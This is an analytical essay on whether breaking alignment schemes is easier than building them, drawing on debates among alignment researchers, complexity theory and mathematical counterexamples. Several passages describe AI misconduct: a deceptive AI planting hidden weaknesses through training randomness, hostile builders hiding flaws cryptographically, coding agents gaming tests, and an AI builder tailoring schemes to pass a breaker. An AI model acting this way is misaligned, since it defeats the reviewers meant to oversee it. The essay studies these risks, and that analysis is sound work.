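# Whether Finding Flaws in Alignment Schemes Is Easier Than Designing Sound Ones

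## The claim that breaking is easier than building

An *alignment scheme* is a proposed way of training, arranging or using an AI system so that it does what its developers intend. For example, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which was used to train ChatGPT, people compare samples of a model's output, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. A *flaw* in a scheme is a situation within its intended scope where it gives an unacceptable result, and a scheme is *sound* if it has no flaws. Training on human feedback has a flaw wherever raters prefer a false answer to a true one.

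Nobody has shown that any alignment scheme is sound for AI systems more capable than the people who supervise them. Some researchers hope that AI systems can still help by attacking the schemes that people or other AIs propose, because finding a flaw in someone else's design seems easier than producing a design without one.

Suppose a café owner who wants clean tables pays staff a bonus for every table they wipe. The owner is the *builder*, the party that proposes a scheme. A waiter is the *breaker*, the party that looks for flaws, and realizes within about a minute that he can collect bonuses by wiping the same clean table twenty times. The owner may need months of revisions to find a rule that no waiter can exploit, and even then may not know that the rule is sound.

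### Four tasks

The café involves four separate tasks, and much of the disagreement about alignment comes from comparing different pairs of them under the same words.

| Task | What it takes | In the café |
|---|---|---|
| Designing | Producing a sound scheme | Writing a bonus rule that pays only for useful work |
| Certifying | Establishing that a given scheme has no flaw at all | Showing that no trick, by any waiter on any day, earns the bonus without useful work |
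| Finding a flaw | Producing a counterexample, a specific case where the scheme fails, starting from the scheme alone | Thinking of the twenty wipes |
| Checking a flaw | Deciding whether a counterexample already in hand is real | Asking whether the rule would pay for the twenty wipes |

Certifying a scheme means showing that it holds in every situation, while a check covers only one, a difference long familiar in computer security. Schneier (2016), in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, relays an argument by the researcher Cormac Herley that an observation can show that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that an arbitrary system is secure. Someone who searches for flaws for a month and finds none has therefore not certified the system.

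People use "verification" and "evaluation" loosely to mean certifying that a scheme is sound, finding a flaw in it, or checking a claimed flaw. The claim that verification is easier than design is very plausible if verification means checking a claimed flaw, but much less plausible if it means certifying a scheme.

### Leike's argument that evaluation is easier

Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, gave the optimistic case at length in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He proposed that people build an AI system just good enough to do alignment research, let it generate most of the work, and spend their own effort on judging the results. They would not have to solve alignment once and for all. The plan saves labour only if judging work takes less effort than producing it, and Leike held that it does in many domains.

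Leike's examples range from formal problems to everyday judgements. Most computer scientists believe that a large class of formal problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match without being able to play as well as the winner. Buyers can compare two smartphones they could never build. Employers evaluate their staff in a small fraction of the time the staff spend working. Leike argued that if these evaluations were essentially random, they would waste effort, and firms that spent little time on them should be outcompeting firms that spent a lot.

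Peer review is the example closest to alignment. Leike estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews of three hours each take 12. When two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on acceptance or rejection 77% of the time. Two committees deciding at random would agree about 62% of the time at a conference that accepts about a quarter of its submissions. Both committees may also miss the same error, so their agreement doesn't show that they were correct. The experiment still supports the modest claim that a short review carries some information about a long piece of work.

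Leike himself named exceptions to the principle. Scribbling your own signature is easier than deciding whether a squiggle is your signature, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether some data is an encrypted dog picture. Food supplements are often of poor quality because buyers cannot test them without a laboratory. He also warned that work made to deceive may be much harder to judge than honest work. A malicious AI could plant a hidden weakness in a model just by controlling the randomness used in training, and a reviewer who did not know this was possible would approve the code. He added that if reviewers dare not run a suspect program, rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding what is wrong with it. He concluded that his supporting examples do not prove the principle holds for alignment research, though he thought they strongly suggested it does.

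Most of these examples concern ranking, such as which phone is nicer or which team is ahead. A buyer who ranks two phones correctly has not established that either battery is safe. Leike's proposal for helping the human judge bears directly on breakers. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, he described an AI assistant that points out possible bugs in another AI's code, and said that confirming a suggested bug is much easier than finding all the bugs. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he compared confirming a bug with finding that same bug. Both comparisons treat checking as the easier task, but neither compares finding a flaw with designing a sound program. Under his proposal, the AI finds flaws and the person checks them, which works only if the AI can find the flaws that matter and the person can recognise them when they are pointed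 out.

Leike had some early evidence that AI can help find flaws. In an OpenAI experiment, people working with a model's written critiques found 50% more flaws than people working alone, although the model was not better than humans at the task. He cautioned that the human raters may not have been very careful, or that even weak models may be good at noticing random flaws. A deceptive builder's flaws would not be random.

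### Doubts about human judgement

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took the opposite view in 2022, arguing that people cannot tell good alignment proposals from bad ones. If he is right, a system trained to produce proposals that people approve of will learn to win approval, and their approval will be weak evidence that the proposals are sound.

Leike answered this kind of pessimism by arguing that if alignment research were no easier to judge than to produce, a human who solved the problem could not convince anybody else, and every developer would have to solve it afresh. The pessimist's premise is therefore a problem for purely human research too. Readers pointed out that this answer overlooks a difference between human and AI proposals. A human researcher's proposal may contain honest mistakes, but nobody has selected it for looking sound while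 being unsound. People who accept a colleague's proposal also rely partly on the colleague's good faith, which is in question when the builder is an AI.

A commenter raised a related worry about Leike's 2022 post *Alignment MVP* (full title "A minimal viable product for alignment"). Leike had written that he finds it much easier to judge whether an alignment idea is promising than to have a good one. The commenter feared that convincing people would be too easy, because informal arguments with hidden flaws often persuade people, as they have in the histories of philosophy and cryptography. Formalizing the argument only partly helps, because it takes an informal argument to connect the formal terms to what people care about. The commenter also asked when people who have learned to distrust their first impression and keep looking for flaws may stop and switch the system on. In terms of the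 four tasks, the question is how a series of searches for flaws ever adds up to a certificate.

A reply in the same discussion insisted that recognition is easier at every level, because recognising a good cipher is easier than inventing one and recognising an attack is easier than devising it. The commenter countered that learning to recognise them also takes effort. Before anyone could judge a modern cipher such as AES, cryptographers had to discover the kinds of attack that a cipher must withstand, and designing AES with that knowledge took perhaps a tenth of the effort. This is a strong point against any comparison that counts only the reviewer's hours. Alignment has no comparable stock of known attacks, so the first competent breakers would have to build one.

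Another participant illustrated the worry with invented numbers. Suppose that, among all texts of a certain length, 2^200 are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer and 2^100 of these are correct. A process that selects only for looking promising then has about a one in 2^100 chance of finding a correct one. A critic objected that the same calculation implies human researchers would almost never succeed, though they write from within the same space of texts and do much better than one in 2^100. The critic thought the outcome depends on the length and quality of the review. In the critic's view, fooling the reviewer is obviously easier than doing good work when the review is short, but good work soon becomes easier than fooling everybody when the review is long and equally well-informed critics point out holes.

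Leike took a middle position in that discussion. He thought unaided people would probably accept some bad proposals. He was fairly optimistic about a weaker claim, that people helped by AI critics would judge proposals better than people helped by AI could produce them. Whether this weaker claim holds depends almost entirely on how good the critics are.

### The exchange on software security

The most careful argument about critics concerned computer programs. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who doubts that AI can take over the hard parts of the work, gave a counterexample in which writing a program with a certain property is trivial but deciding whether an arbitrary program has it is impossible. Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, replied in the comments.

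Christiano began by arguing that most people's confidence in the principle comes from experience rather than mathematics: reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit, and users can tell that software is useful without being able to write it. These are the situations in which people delegate work, so they bear on whether people can delegate to AI. Hard borderline cases need not matter, because if you cannot judge the quality of a contractor's work, you can send it back and ask for something clearer.

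Wentworth answered that reviewing looks easy because reviewers are allowed to miss errors. If missing an error in a paper carried a death sentence, he argued, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. Similarly, catching fraud is easier than committing it only if the investigator isn't expected to catch all of it. Sending unclear work back does not help against an adversary, who will look for work that seems clear but is wrong. His third example was security, where he said that writing secure software is easier than verifying that software is secure.

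Christiano replied that under the threat of a death sentence, nobody would dare to write papers either. He argued that a meaningful chance of detecting fraud is enough to make delegation work. He agreed with Wentworth that establishing that *arbitrary* software is secure is much harder than writing secure software. He attributed the difficulty to the fact that an attacker can hide one weakness in one place, while a defender has to watch the whole program.

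Christiano then argued that it is very hard to tell whether code has a security problem, but in practice quite easy to confirm a *correct* claim that it has one. People can therefore have an AI look for vulnerabilities and check its findings themselves, without having to certify the code. The case for AI breakers rests on this step. Christiano challenged Wentworth to produce a real vulnerability that remains hard to confirm after someone has pointed it out.

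Wentworth did not give an example of such a vulnerability, but he argued that this was only weak evidence against their being common. If they were common, people would mostly fail to notice them, and anyone who displayed one would have trouble convincing others that it was real. He suggested looking at contests in deliberately obscure programming, and at juries. Jury verdicts are notoriously unreliable, which suggested to him that an ordinary juror can fail to see a real error in one side's case even after the other side's lawyer points it out. Another commenter found the jury example unconvincing, because jurors may also misunderstand the legal test or choose to ignore it.

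Christiano responded with ways of looking:

- Search for intermediate cases, flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm, or that only an expert can confirm. If impossible cases exist, merely difficult ones should show up as well.
- Try to construct a hard-to-confirm flaw on purpose, or find out whether other people believe that they could.
- Work where reality settles the matter. If Alice cannot explain her vulnerability to anyone's satisfaction, she can still attack the system and succeed.

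He had also read results from a contest for programs that hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could quickly recognise the tricks once someone pointed them out. He then left the discussion.

Christiano's argument is the stronger one for software. A working attack convinces people who cannot follow the reasoning behind it, so Wentworth's worry about flaws that nobody can recognise is much weaker there. But Christiano's claim covers only correct reports, and a breaker who files many reports also files false ones. Larson's *The vulnerability might be in the proof-of-concept* describes a pattern familiar from open-source projects, in which a reporter submits demonstration code that itself contains the weakness, uses the project's code somewhere in it, and blames the project. Each such report takes a maintainer effort to handle. *Can you just vibe vulnerabilities?*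 recounts a similar case with an AI breaker. Claude reported that it could get around a supposed safety option in a program called htmltree, and its demonstration worked. But the program's manual showed that the option had never been a safety measure. The demonstration did not establish a flaw, because whether a result is unacceptable depends on what the builder meant the program to do.

The other qualification came from a reader, who asked what use it is to keep fixing the problems an AI points out if nobody can trust the AI when it finally reports that there are none. Christiano did not reply. Arithmetic gives part of the answer. If ten of 100 schemes are sound, and a breaker exposes 90% of the flawed ones without raising any false alarms, it exposes 81 and leaves 19, of which ten are sound. The share of sound schemes has risen from 10% to 53%. If the breaker exposes only half of the flawed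 schemes, 55 survive and the share rises to just 18%. So the loop helps, but how much depends on how many flaws the breaker misses, and a list of the flaws it has found does not reveal that number. Repeated repair makes this problem worse, because each round removes only the flaws that this breaker can detect.

### The dispute since then

Wentworth later traced much of his disagreement with Christiano to this single issue. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, his best guess was that Christiano considers solutions generally easy to verify, which would make delegation workable almost everywhere. Wentworth thinks people fail to verify even ordinary household goods. For example, a badly placed chair and screen make the neck sore hours later, and it takes some thought to connect the pain with the desk. He argued that the properties that are easy to check seldom include all those that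 matter. A reader replied that a chair's central property, that you can sit on it, is easy to check. That may be enough for a chair, but the main concern with an alignment scheme is often a rare, delayed failure.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), Joe Carlsmith argues that some kinds of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others, rather than treating the question as one of general principle. He is most hopeful about work that people can judge by experiment or by formal methods such as mathematical proof. What he calls conceptual alignment research can rely on neither and depends on human judgement of arguments. He proposes automating the checkable kind first, doing an enormous amount of it, and using the results to make automating the conceptual kind safe. He thinks there is a real chance of success but finds failure unfortunately plausible.

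Carlsmith's division fits the software exchange well. Christiano's strongest argument relied on Alice being able to attack the system and win, which is an experiment. A breaker attacking a scheme for an existing model can often run an experiment too, but for a future model the breaker usually has only an argument, so Wentworth's worry about flaws that reviewers fail to recognise applies again.

Experience with coding agents, AI systems that write and change software on their own, has made some researchers less confident of the general principle. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that verifying what such agents produce has become harder than producing it. Users never state their intentions completely, so any automatic test only approximates what they want. Training then widens the gap, either because the agent learns to pass the test without doing the job or because the scores become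 too similar to guide improvement. This evidence concerns judging whether a whole piece of work does what somebody wanted, a task close to certifying. It has little bearing on Christiano's narrower claim about checking one reported flaw, though the htmltree case shows that unclear intentions can cause trouble there as well.

### Two objections

The narrower claim faces two objections that the argument over software did not settle. The first is that a failure may be as hard to demonstrate as to prevent. Christiano's breaker presents a specific vulnerability, but a breaker may have good reason to suspect that a model misbehaves on some rare input without being able to produce that input. Whoever is meant to verify the flaw then has nothing to check, and a builder trying to prevent the failure is in no worse a position than the breaker.

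Breaking a scheme may also require knowledge of the deployed system. The waiter could find a way around the bonus rule without trying it out because everyone knows how waiters and diners behave. Whether a training method leaves a future AI system honest depends on what that system learns, what it can do and where people use it. Before the system exists, a breaker may have to predict all this as accurately as the builder does. Afterwards the breaker can examine the system directly, but the flaw may already have caused harm.

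## What the comparison with NP problems shows

The belief Leike cited, that solutions to formal problems are often easier to check than to find, comes from complexity theory, which studies how computation time grows with problem size. The belief can be stated exactly. Of the four tasks, it compares checking a flaw with finding one. It has much less bearing on whether finding a flaw is easier than designing a sound scheme.

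### P, NP and coNP

Suppose a host has to seat 30 wedding guests, and some pairs of guests have quarrelled and cannot share a table. If she has two large tables, she can quickly find a seating plan or show that none exists. She seats one guest at the first table, everyone who has quarrelled with him at the second, everyone who has quarrelled with those people at the first, and so on, starting again with a new guest whenever the chain of quarrels runs out. If this puts two people who have quarrelled at the same table, no plan exists. Whether a plan exists is therefore a question in the class *P*, which consists of yes-or-no questions that some method answers in a time limited by a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Complexity theorists treat these as the questions that computers can answer quickly.

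With three tables, nobody knows a method that is quick for every guest list. There are about 206 trillion ways to place 30 guests at three tables. Clever methods skip most of them but can still be very slow on long, awkward lists. But anyone can quickly check a finished plan by going through the quarrels one at a time. The class *NP* consists of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a short proof that can be checked quickly, as the seating plan can. Every question in P is also in NP, because someone who can answer a question quickly does not need the proof. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some questions in NP have no quick method. The three-table problem is *NP-complete*, so a quick method for it would yield a quick method for everything in NP.

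Now suppose that no plan exists and the host has to convince the bride's mother of this. The question "Is it impossible to seat these guests?" belongs to *coNP*, the class of questions where every "no" has a short proof, in this case a plan that works. Sometimes a "yes" also has a short proof, such as four guests who have all quarrelled with one another and only three tables to seat them at. But most complexity theorists believe that NP and coNP are different. If they are right, then whatever proof system the host uses, some impossible guest lists have no short proof of impossibility.

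P ≠ NP remains unproved. In November 2026 Anthropic released a proof of a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, about how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain polynomials. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote that researchers have considered the conjecture a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. The proof had passed a computer check, but no human mathematician had yet checked it, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. A proof of P ≠ NP would change little in the argument about breakers, since almost everyone in it already assumes P ≠ NP.

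### The four tasks as formulas

Safe(s, x) means that scheme s behaves acceptably in situation x. We assume for now that a computer can quickly check whether this is true, and that schemes and situations have short descriptions.

| Task | Question | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a flaw | Is Safe(s, x) false for this s and this x? | P |
| Finding a flaw | Is there an x for which Safe(s, x) is false? | NP |
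| Certifying | Is Safe(s, x) true for every x? | coNP |
| Designing | Is there an s such that Safe(s, x) is true for every x? | Σ₂, one level above NP and coNP |

Σ₂ ("sigma two") belongs to the *polynomial hierarchy*, a series of complexity classes in which each level adds another switch between "there is" and "for every".

The conjecture that P ≠ NP concerns the difference between checking a flaw and finding one. If it is true, no method quickly finds the flaws of every flawed scheme, even though each flaw is quick to check. That supports the part of Leike's plan in which a person checks what an AI breaker reports, but it gives no reason to expect the breaker to succeed, because the breaker has to generate x just as the builder has to generate s. If P equalled NP, breaking would be quick, but so would certifying and designing, because the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to P.

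A method that always finds a flaw when one exists can also certify that a scheme has none, so with such a method the two tasks take the same time. But a breaker can also use a method that finds only some flaws, which isn't enough for certification. A breaker who succeeds can also give other people a short demonstration of the flaw, while a certifier who has searched every case may have only the record of the search to show.

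In general, designing a sound scheme is at least as hard as certifying that a scheme is sound. If the builder may use only one scheme, a sound scheme exists exactly when that one is sound, so a method that quickly solved every design problem would also quickly certify every scheme. Nobody has found a way to turn a fast method for certifying schemes into a fast method for designing them, and most complexity theorists doubt that there is one.

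*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves an exact version of this for image classifiers. It studies ReLU networks, a common and simple type of neural network, and calls a network robust on a picture if no sufficiently small change to the picture alters its label. Deciding whether such a change exists is NP-complete, and certifying that none exists is coNP-complete. Finding parameters that make the network robust is Σ₂-complete, even for a single picture. The proof works because a ReLU network can compute any logical formula, so one can be built in which some nearby picture changes the label exactly when a given logic puzzle has a solution. For the design problem, the network's parameters fill in one half of the puzzle and the picture fills in the other.

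These networks are constructions, and Marro and Lombardi did not ask how often training would produce similar ones. They conjecture that the gap also exists in practice, because programs that solve "there is … for every" puzzles do much worse than programs that solve plain "there is" puzzles. But the theorem covers only the worst case, and individual design problems can be trivial. For example, a network that labels every picture "cat" is perfectly robust, and design becomes hard when the network must also be useful.

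### A press with 20 switches

A factory press's control program might read 20 switches, each on or off, and have to keep the press from closing while its guard is open. The switches have 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible settings, and suppose the program breaks the rule at exactly one of them. Someone who already has that setting can confirm the flaw with one test. Someone who knows nothing about the program and tries settings in random order needs about half a million tests on average to find it. Certifying a repaired program by testing every setting takes all 1,048,576 tests, or about one second at a million tests a second.

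With 60 switches there are about 1.15 × 10^18 settings, and testing them all at the same speed takes about 36,500 years. A blind search for the one bad setting takes half as long on average, while checking a reported setting still takes one test. Going from 20 switches to 60 therefore makes finding a bad setting far slower relative to checking one, but finding it is still only twice as fast as certifying that there is none.

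Finding a flaw has a much larger advantage over certifying a design when flaws are common. If 1,000 of the original 1,048,576 settings were bad, a random search would find one after about 1,050 tests on average, while certifying the design would still require testing every setting. Breaking a new design probably feels easy so often because the design has many flaws and the breaker needs only one. The breaker's advantage shrinks as the builder repairs the flaws that are easiest to find.

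A breaker who can read the program can use the code to narrow her search. If it shows that switch 7 matters only when switch 12 is on, she can skip a quarter of the settings, because with switch 12 off she needs to try only one position of switch 7. How much time such reasoning can save in general is an open question. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, the time needed to solve a standard family of logic puzzles called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the hypothesis with a faster algorithm for counting a puzzle's solutions. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, nobody independent had yet validated the result, and the algorithm is still too slow to show that P equals NP.

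If the result holds, it helps people trying to certify a scheme as much as people trying to break it, because a count of zero bad cases is a certificate. But it may not help either group much. Translating a long safety test into a 3-SAT puzzle adds a variable for nearly every step of the test, so a method that is fast for a puzzle of that size can still be slower than trying the situations one at a time.

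The builder, unlike the breaker, can rewrite the program so that closing the press depends on only 3 switches: the guard, the start button and the emergency stop. That leaves 8 cases, which he can check by hand. This makes the press less useful, because it can no longer adjust to the thickness of the metal or run from an automatic feed. Checking 8 cases is enough only because the safety rule does not involve the other 17 switches. If the danger also depended on a factor that the program ignored, the builder would have to show that each of the 8 responses was acceptable for every value of that factor.

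### Writing a program that halts

Wentworth's counterexample relies on the same freedom to choose something simple. A program *halts* if it eventually stops instead of running forever. It is trivial to write a program that halts, such as one that prints "hello" and stops. But Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts. Suppose such a decider existed. A programmer could then write a program that passes its own code to the decider and does the opposite of the answer, looping forever if the answer is "halts" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever". The decider would be wrong about this program either way, so it cannot exist.

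Wentworth concluded that verification is easier than generation only among problems in NP, which are by definition the problems whose solutions are easy to verify. He thought this was a much less impressive claim than the slogan that verification is easier in general.

His example compares producing one program of the writer's choice with judging every program that anyone could write. Several readers objected that the "hello" program obviously halts. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a Cambridge centre for research on existential risk, raises a similar objection to a claim that nobody could ever show a superintelligent AI to be safe. It gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes, whose behaviour is easy to predict. Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, rules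 out a procedure that works for arbitrary programs, but it doesn't stop anyone from understanding a particular one. *Design, Implement and Verify* adds that programmers develop a program together with their understanding of why it works, rather than starting from an arbitrary program and then trying to prove that it works.

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, but point out that builders could still assemble models from a finite set of operations already proven to be aligned. This is the three-switch press example on a larger scale. The theorems don't establish how capable such a system could be.

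Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, objected that Wentworth had misunderstood P and NP. They are classes of yes-or-no questions, and the definition of NP does not fix what form a proof must take. Checking a proof may well be harder than generating it if the form is fixed, but not if any valid form will do. Given an algorithm that finds a proof whenever there is one, we can define a new form of proof that is just a blank page, checked by running that algorithm. Checking then takes no longer than generating did. Kosoy noted that this part is trivial, since it only restates that P lies inside NP. The substantive claim of P ≠ NP is that for some questions, checking is quick in some system of proof, while generating is slow in every system.

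Kosoy is right about the theory, but the blank-page construction does little to help someone reviewing an AI's proposals. It assumes the reviewer has the generator's algorithm and can rely on it. It also concerns proofs about a given program, whereas Wentworth's programmer chooses the program. Someone who can choose an object can easily produce one that others find hard to judge. For example, a computer can multiply two large primes instantly, but nobody knows a quick way to tell from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors. The difficulty disappears if whoever made the number supplies the two primes.

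### Refusing work that is hard to check

A client can require work to come with something that makes it easy to check, such as a number's prime factors. Christiano advises clients to send back unclear work, and in the comments on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* he applied this to the halting example. A client who wants a program that halts can reject one that stops only if it finds a contradiction in arithmetic. Another commenter turned this into a rule in which the builder delivers a proof along with the program, and the client sends back any pair whose proof is too hard to check. Many websites do something similar. Because it is difficult to tell whether arbitrary HTML is harmless, they let users write only in a simpler format.

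Some of the impossibility results for AI leave room for this strategy. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that no procedure for certifying highly expressive AI systems can avoid mistakes, certify every safe system, and finish in a reasonable time, all at once. A client who refuses difficult work will send some safe systems back to the builder, but can still certify others without mistakes and in a reasonable time. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every case of acceptable behaviour once the cases are complex enough, so it recommends that each case arrive with its own certificate.

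Some true claims are easier to prove than others. "This number has two prime factors" has a short proof, but "This plan contains no hidden message" is a claim about every possible way of hiding one. As a commenter told Wentworth, showing people the plan does not make that claim easy to verify, even when it is true. If NP and coNP differ, some sound schemes have no short proof of soundness, and a client who requires one will reject them along with the flawed schemes. Nobody knows whether any useful scheme for a very capable AI has a proof short enough for the client to accept.

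Marro and Lombardi showed that a system can also refuse single cases instead of whole schemes. Their method, Counter-Attack, searches the neighbourhood of each picture for a small change that would alter the label. If the search finds one, the system withholds its answer and passes the picture to a person or a slower model. If an attacker has altered a picture slightly so that the network mislabels it, the search finds the original, which is a close neighbour with a different label. To avoid this, the attacker must move further from the original and find a picture whose whole neighbourhood shares the wrong label. That is a "there is … for every" problem, so the attacker's task is now the Σ₂ one and the defender's is only NP-hard.

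The reversal is real, but the defender has to run an exact search for every picture, which is feasible only for small networks. If the network isn't robust, the system withholds most of its answers. Counter-Attack also guards only against small changes, which a computer can measure. Most failures that worry alignment researchers have no such measure.

### Where alignment departs from the analogy

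The table of formulas assumes that a computer can evaluate Safe quickly, that situations have short descriptions, and that difficulty means worst-case difficulty. The press satisfies the first two assumptions, but most alignment schemes satisfy neither.

Nobody can write down a definition of Safe for an assistant that gives medical or political advice. People have to judge the results, and they may judge wrongly or disagree with each other. Even an outcome everyone would agree on may take months to appear. If evaluating a single case takes a long investigation, checking a flaw is no longer in P, and P ≠ NP has no bearing on whether checking a flaw is easier than finding one.

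Situations are also long. There are about 10^4,699 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000, and an AI agent's situation may also include months of email, a company's files and other people's reactions. The breaker has no access to some of this, such as how people will use a system that does not exist yet. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) collects formal results on what happens when inputs can grow. For a simplified version of the transformer, the network design behind current language models, verifying even simple properties can take memory that grows exponentially. Another result, by Agarwal, is that deciding whether a system has a non-trivial alignment property is NP-hard for simple feed-forward networks and impossible in general for architectures that can run any program. The paper adds that some restricted systems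 may still be easy to verify.

Worst-case results can make the breaker's task look harder than it is. Aaronson explains in *Is the P vs. NP problem ill-posed?* that NP-complete problems might be efficiently solvable on average even if P ≠ NP. Marro and Lombardi's experiments fit this possibility. They used an exact solver to find the smallest change to each picture that altered a network's label, testing networks of about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters on roughly 2,250 pictures from each of two standard collections. A pool of seven quick, inexact attacks found changes that were on average only 2% to 5% larger. Marro and Lombardi left out the 12% to 16% of cases where the solver did not reach an exact answer, and those may be the harder ones. The networks are also tiny by current standards, because the exact solver could not handle large ones.

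The worst case matters even less if occasional failures are tolerable. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) proves that verifying that an AI's policy is perfectly safe is coNP-complete, and extends the result to policies with a small permitted error rate. But that rate must be below the smallest possible non-zero rate, so the extension still permits no errors. A client who can tolerate one failure in 1,000 cases has a much easier job. If the AI fails at least that often, 3,000 random tests have a chance of about 95% or more of revealing a failure. Such a test may be enough for a chatbot that sometimes gives a clumsy answer, but it is no use against a catastrophic failure that occurs once in a billion cases, or against a user who deliberately looks for failures.

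We also can't safely assume that real cases are easier than the worst case when the builder is hostile. A hostile builder can use methods from cryptography to choose a scheme whose flaw is hard to find, just as someone can multiply two large primes to get a number that is hard to factor.

### What a failed search proves

A search that finds nothing is not a certificate, but it may still be evidence. Bayes' rule gives its strength, and the earlier arithmetic about 100 schemes is one case of it. Let p be the share of schemes that are flawed before anyone attacks them, and c the *catch rate*, the share of flawed schemes in which the breaker finds a flaw. If the breaker never raises a false alarm, the probability that a scheme is flawed even though it passed is

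p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + 1 − p).

If 90% of schemes are flawed, as assumed earlier, a scheme that passes a breaker that catches 60% of flawed schemes still has a 78% chance of being flawed. If the breaker catches 95%, the chance falls to 31%. The breaker would have to catch about 99.9% to reduce it to 1%.

More breakers help if they miss different flaws. Suppose five breakers each catch 60% of flawed schemes, independently of one another. Together they let through about 1% of the flawed schemes, and roughly 8% of the schemes that survive are flawed. If all five miss exactly the same schemes, 78% of the survivors are flawed, the same as with one breaker. Five copies of one AI model are likely to be closer to the second case.

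Effort is also a poor guide to the catch rate. If the press has 60 switches and a single bad setting, a full day of random tests at a million a second has about a one in 13 million chance of finding it. Someone who was 90% sure that the press had such a flaw should still be 90% sure if those tests find nothing. With 20 switches, systematic testing at the same rate would check every setting in about a second.

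A breaker's record on earlier schemes gives an estimate of the catch rate c if the new scheme's flaws are similar. When the builder is an AI that knows how the breaker works and wants its scheme to pass, that estimate will probably be too high.

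## Mathematical conjectures: proofs against counterexamples

Mathematics is a cleaner test of whether breaking is easier than building, because mathematicians usually end up agreeing on whether a claim has failed. A *conjecture* is a statement that someone has proposed as true without being able to prove it. Many conjectures say that every object of some kind has a certain property. A proof must cover all of these objects, often infinitely many, while a single object without the property is a flaw that refutes the conjecture. Designing corresponds only loosely to thinking of a statement that is both true and worth proving.

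### One number against all of them

In 1919 George Pólya drew attention to the claim that, up to any limit, at least half of the whole numbers have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. Up to 10, the numbers that do are 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 (2 × 2 × 2), exactly half. The claim holds for every limit from 2 to 906,150,256 and fails at 906,150,257. Someone checking the numbers in order, one a second without a break, would find only support for it for almost 29 years.

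Franz Mertens's conjecture of 1897 was harder to refute. It concerns a running total over the positive whole numbers, written M(x) for the total up to x. Numbers divisible by a square larger than 1 (such as 4, 8 and 9) add nothing. Each remaining number adds 1 if it has an even number of prime factors and subtracts 1 if it has an odd number. The total up to 10 is −1. Mertens conjectured that M(x) stays between −√x and √x for every x greater than 1.

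Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the Mertens conjecture in 1985 without finding an explicit counterexample, as Hurst (2016) confirms in *Computations of the Mertens Function and Improved Bounds on the Mertens Conjecture*. Kim and Nguyen (2025) explain the method in *On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture*. If the conjecture is true, the ratio of M(x) to √x behaves like a sum of waves, one for each zero of the Riemann zeta function. The heights of the waves add up to infinity, so the ratio will pass 1 if enough waves peak close together. Odlyzko and te Riele used a recently invented algorithm to find a place where many of the waves nearly line up, and showed that the ratio must exceed 1.06 somewhere.

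By a theorem of János Pintz, such a place gives an upper limit on the smallest counterexample. Kim and Nguyen used the theorem to prove that a counterexample exists below about exp(1.96 × 10^19), a number with some 8.5 billion billion digits. The search took barely half a day on one processor core. The smallest counterexample could be far below that limit, but it is above 10^16, because Hurst computed M(x) for every x up to 10^16 without finding one. *A round of Pintz to celebrate oscillations in sums* (2025) describes attempts to find its exact position as futile at present.

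Mathematicians learned four decades ago that the Mertens conjecture is false, but nobody has found a specific number for which it fails. Anyone with the right software can check the evidence that such a number exists by adding up the waves at the place Kim and Nguyen report. But refuting the conjecture required deep theory about the zeta function, much as proving it would have.

### The unit distance conjecture

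In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. A 100-by-100 grid of points spaced 1 apart has 19,800 such pairs, about two per point. Erdős found that a suitably rescaled grid has more, and that the number per point keeps growing as n grows, though extremely slowly. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better. For any fixed exponent greater than 1, such as 1.01 or 1.001, the number of pairs should be less than n raised to that exponent once n is large enough.

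On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model, not specialised in mathematics, had disproved the conjecture. The model proved that, for some fixed power above 1, infinitely many arrangements have at least as many pairs as the number of points raised to that power. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that the power can be 1.014.

No single arrangement of points could have refuted Erdős's conjecture, because it is about what eventually happens as n grows. The counterexample is an infinite family of arrangements, and the model had to prove that they all have enough pairs. Refuting the conjecture therefore required covering infinitely many cases, which was supposed to be necessary only for proving one.

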